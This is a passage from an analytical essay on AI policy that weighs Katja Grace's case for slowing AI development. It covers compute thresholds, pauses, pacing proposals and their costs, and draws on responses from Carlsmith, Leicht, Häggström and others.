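Each player does best by matching the other. If Player 2 builds, Player 1 gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. If Player 2 holds back, Player 1 gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building. With these payoffs, a country that expected its rival to hold back would have no reason to race.

With Grace's payoffs, matching the other player is best when the chance of doom is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, a player should always build, including at the 5–10% that she reports as the typical answer from AI researchers. But extinction is surely worse than losing everything to a rival. If it counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, matching becomes best from about 8% upwards. Two governments could therefore agree about the odds and still disagree about whether they are in a race, if only one of them thinks foreign domination is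 nearly as bad as extinction.

Gan assumes that a country gains more by advancing alone than by mutual restraint, so each country is tempted to cheat and an agreement requires inspections. In one example, the inspections become too expensive to sustain after about 19 months. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster, and inspectors would have less time to notice. This overhang would be a problem even if both countries wanted the pause.

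In Grace's more detailed model, a player whose rival is racing all-out should put everything into safety even if unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, because half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer. But this benefit comes from the safety work, so a country whose blunt rules had slowed its safety researchers would have less safety work to share.

### Which kinds of obstruction help

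A limit on very large training runs, or on the supply of chips, has the best chance of passing the s/c test. It directly slows the development of stronger models, while lawmaking and safety research that needs little computing power can continue. It fails if rivals it doesn't cover can keep going by themselves. It would also hold back safety research that needs a lot of computing power. To address this, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, on research that they publish. Companies would have little reason to use that share to get ahead, since their competitors would see the results. Regulators could then protect safety research without having to identify which research is safety research.

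Requiring paperwork for all AI research probably wouldn't make AI safer, because large companies can hire people to handle it, while a small safety group may lose months. Rules about finished products may not help either, because they can occupy a company's safety staff while research on the next model continues.

Public dislike could have different effects depending on its target. If people disapprove of building ever more powerful AI, a talented graduate might choose safety research instead, which lowers c and raises s. If they dislike anyone who works on AI, she might choose a career outside the field.

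Light rules, such as a duty to publish safety plans, hardly slow anything, so their value has to come from elsewhere. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) thinks they can do little directly about AI that pursues the wrong goals. They might still reveal frightening incidents and help governments learn who can build advanced AI, knowledge that a stricter law would require. Dickens found the evidence inconclusive on whether weak rules lead to strong ones. Politicians might get used to regulating AI, or decide that they had already dealt with it.

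## What blunt slowing costs, and how pause campaigns use the argument

A reader on LessWrong, a forum that carried Grace's essay, noticed that her case for blunt slowing is hard to reconcile with her toothpaste defence against the charge of Luddism. The reader concluded that blunt slowing is "far more Luddite" than rejecting one bad technology, does more harm, and gives people better reasons to oppose it. The reader still thought blunt slowing might be worthwhile, given the risk of extinction.

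Grace could reply that dangerous research isn't so hard to identify, and that campaigners could target only that. But the reader warned that telling the world which research might lead to an all-powerful machine also tells ambitious researchers what to work on. The reader suggested waiting until a leading researcher proposes a route to human-level AI, then explaining how that route would go badly, without discussing whether it would work.

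This second worry made more sense in 2022 than it does now. AI companies already know that large training runs produce powerful models, so a rule about large runs reveals little to them. A rule that named an obscure but promising method would still draw attention to it. The charge of Luddism hasn't weakened in the same way. Grace can answer that slowing AI is worth the harm to good technologies, but that depends on how large the harm is.

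### What caution has cost

Grace and Alexander both gave nuclear power as an example of successful obstruction, but obstructing it can kill many people. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution was killing about 1,100 more people a year. Two climate scientists, Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, estimated in 2013 that the world's reactors had prevented about 1.84 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. That figure depends heavily on how much of the reactors' electricity would otherwise have come from coal.

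Opponents of nuclear power wanted to be safer, but the fossil-fuel plants used instead of reactors were more dangerous. Hardly anyone noticed the resulting deaths, because a death from soot looks like any other death from heart or lung disease. The case supports Grace's claim that people can obstruct a technology without understanding it, but it also shows that they can make themselves less safe by doing so. AI differs in that a country that delays a more powerful model can mostly carry on with the models it has, whereas a country that gives up reactors has to get its electricity from something else.

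The harm from slowing AI depends a lot on which AI is slowed. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings of the scans. The software needs far less computing power than a leading chatbot, so a limit on the largest training runs would not affect it. But a slow licensing process for every AI system, or a general distaste for anything called AI, could delay it for years in countries that don't yet use it, without making anyone safer from extinction.

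Other benefits may require the models that worry Grace. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in saying this. But he also has a personal reason to care about delay, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

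### How much risk a year of delay must remove

On 10 November 2026, Grace replied to people who worry about over-regulation that the stakes of regulating too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little. Rough arithmetic shows when this is true.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that powerful AI would prevent a third of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented, equal to 0.25% of the eight billion people alive today. Counting only those people, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points.

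Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% needs the delay to remove only a fortieth of the danger, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. For those who count future generations, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. Grace's reply is therefore strong for people who already think catastrophe is fairly likely, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree. It also assumes that the delay removes some risk. If a rule slows protective work as much as it slows AI, the delay may do very little to reduce the risk, despite the 20 million deaths.

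Grace puts unintended slowing from bad regulation "in the same bucket" as regulating too much. In an online exchange, one person similarly suggested that agencies tend to over-regulate and that for AI this would be a good thing. Another replied that governments regulate badly rather than too much, cracking down on skateboarding but not on shoplifting. This person expected many rules about bias in AI and almost none that would stop it from killing everyone. Such rules might slow AI slightly, or they might only convince voters that somebody had dealt with the problem. Mis-regulation that raises the risk, as in 1a3orn's stories, doesn't belong in the same category.

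### Whether a stopped field would start again

Grace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she says, people probably won't forget about it.

The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause might slow AI progress even after it ends, without anyone forgetting how to build AI. On this account, progress depends on better chips and growing investment, and investment depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors, who would be slow to come back, and only chips would keep improving. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

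This is a good argument that a short pause could turn into a long one, but a much weaker argument that development would never restart. If chips keep improving, restarting gets cheaper each year, until somebody can do it without money from nervous investors. AI funding also went through long slumps in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and the field recovered both times.

Nuclear power is a more worrying precedent. After the late 1970s, American utilities went more than thirty years without starting to build a reactor that they later finished, even though electricity was still useful. But utilities could burn coal and gas instead, and there is no such obvious substitute for an AI that cures diseases. Grace is probably right that a permanent halt is unlikely, though a delay of several decades seems quite possible. By the arithmetic above, a thirty-year delay would need to reduce the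 risk by about 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### Carlsmith's brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, starts from a position similar to Grace's in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safety work takes time, so people who admit that slowing down might be humanity's only way to survive, but still refuse to do it, are in effect planning to die.

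Carlsmith most wants the option to slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger, which he calls "building the brakes". Using that option well requires judging the danger, so he treats restraint as one of three things that safety depends on, alongside progress in safety research and the ability to judge how risky the next step is. Blunt slowing doesn't require that judgment, but it wears out people's patience while the risk is low, and it may have been lifted by the time the risk is high.

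Carlsmith also takes the costs of restraint more seriously than Grace does. An international agreement could concentrate power in whoever runs it. Restraint could give ground to authoritarian governments, and a badly executed attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. These harms are different in kind from a late cancer treatment. A tyranny run by the body that controls the world's computing power could be a catastrophe on something like the scale Grace wants to prevent, so the badness of extinction isn't enough to show that the cost is minuscule. Carlsmith still thinks people should try hard to make restraint work.

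Better algorithms make a long restraint harder to keep up. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, and researchers halve that number every year. After three years it would need 1,250 chips, and after ten years about ten. Inspectors can find a building with 10,000 chips, but to find ten they would have to look almost everywhere. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, describes a conference panel where Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for a ban lasting a year or two, since the largest training runs rely on huge data centres and on chips from a few suppliers. His objection becomes more plausible the longer the ban lasts, unless the ban also slows research on algorithms.

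### What the essay changed

The best evidence of the essay's influence comes from LessWrong users' review of the site's 2022 posts. One reviewer guessed that the influence was large, though hard to judge. Around the time Grace published, the reviewer and many others had changed their strategies, and slowing AI became a much more common goal. Another reader recalled saying in July 2021 that they wished dangerous research could be "really cringe". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reader had since come to disagree with him, because people do seem to find the genetic engineering of humans cringe.

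This credit comes from people in Grace's own circle, and the timing makes it hard to know how much she deserves. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay came out, and many people would surely have started to worry about the speed of AI without reading it.

Her influence on public campaigns is more doubtful. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter pointed out that society had already held back other technologies, such as human cloning. Grace had used the same example three months earlier, but it is an obvious one, so its appearance in the letter doesn't show her influence. The letter also didn't simply apply her views, since a pause on the next large language model is close to the case she worried about in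 her 2023 interview, where companies hold back what everyone can see while the underlying progress continues.

The first LessWrong reviewer called the essay one of the most important posts of 2022, but was uneasy that campaigns to slow AI had since gained support with complaints about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and the effect on romantic relationships. The reviewer thought that anyone who accepted such arguments would have to oppose a large share of technological progress, which has done humanity much good. The reviewer added that working with people who held these views might still be right, but that it was hard to do without starting to share them.

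If, as Grace argues, dislike slows AI whatever the reason for it, a campaigner has little reason to correct a supporter who dislikes AI for a bad reason. That could work for a while, but someone who opposes AI because of copyright might drop out once companies start paying writers, and someone who opposes it because of jobs might be content with a law that protects jobs and does nothing about extinction. Grace is less worried about this. In her November post, she rejects the picture of the public as a "wild and crazy god" that it would be reckless to wake.

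### Halting AI development

A demand to stop everything requires the least discernment. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what the pause would be for, and argued that it could make an AI takeover more likely.

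In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

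Ending even a simple halt requires judgment. Carlsmith distinguishes stopping progress from approving the next step once it is safe enough. Governments that approve steps together may need to show each other their companies' algorithms, which they might refuse to do. A regulator who doesn't understand AI could start a halt, but would then have to keep it going too long, end it on an arbitrary date, or find somebody who does understand AI.

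In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one leading company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. The company can define the pause by its own teams and projects, which makes it much easier to carry out than a general one. This is nearly the opposite of blunt slowing, because the people who decide what to stop know what each team does. It also speeds up safety research while slowing capabilities research, but getting a company to agree to it is difficult.

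### Setting a threshold

A computing-power threshold replaces most of this judgment with a number. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's law on advanced AI uses 10^26. These thresholds determine who must follow safety rules, but a government could also use a threshold to decide which training runs to forbid.

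An official can apply such a rule without knowing how a language model works. It would spare the software that analyzes breast scans, so it answers much of the LessWrong reader's objection. But somebody has to understand AI well enough to set the threshold and to lower it as algorithms improve. If nobody lowers it, the rule gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. A threshold for single training runs also misses experiments that are individually small but together use a lot of computing power.

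### Pacing

Pacing the frontier means controlling how fast the most advanced AI progresses, without halting it. Amodei called for this in September 2026 because he thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. He said progress would "still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

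In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) prefers pacing AI to pausing it, because he thinks stopping and then restarting in a worse position would be a blunder. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He suggests that governments combine limits on inputs such as computing power, safety tests that a model must pass before development continues, and caps on how much progress is allowed at a time.

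Limits on inputs need the least discernment because officials can count chips, but Leicht thinks companies could game these limits fairly easily. Safety tests need much more, since someone has to know what a dangerous model would do and how to detect it. A limit on progress requires a way to measure progress, which is hard when a model can improve greatly at mathematics and hardly at all at something else.

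On 30 November 2026, Amodei made his proposal more specific. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the proposal's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. It is meant to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one ever more quickly.

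Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will begin with 14 days and is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's wait "a first small step". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

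Häggström supposes, optimistically by his own account, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days add up to about a year to a year and a half. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The longer delay would be about as long as some that Grace thought worth having, but much shorter than the many years Lifland wants.

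The waiting period is easy to count but less blunt than it sounds, because someone must decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. For now Anthropic decides this for itself, and Karpf doubts that the industry should be trusted to police itself. He grants that Amodei may be sincere, but notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Outside evaluators with the same access as an employee could give the government some ability to judge for itself, if it can hire people who know what to look for.

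Leicht expects politicians to act whether or not anyone has worked out the details. If there is no clever method, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as closing a company or two, banning the release of new models, outlawing self-improvement, or making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. By Grace's argument, any of these would slow AI, and most of them probably would. A ban on releases is the least promising, because research could continue out of public view. Giving all the computing power to customers would directly limit research, but it would also stop safety research that uses the same chips.
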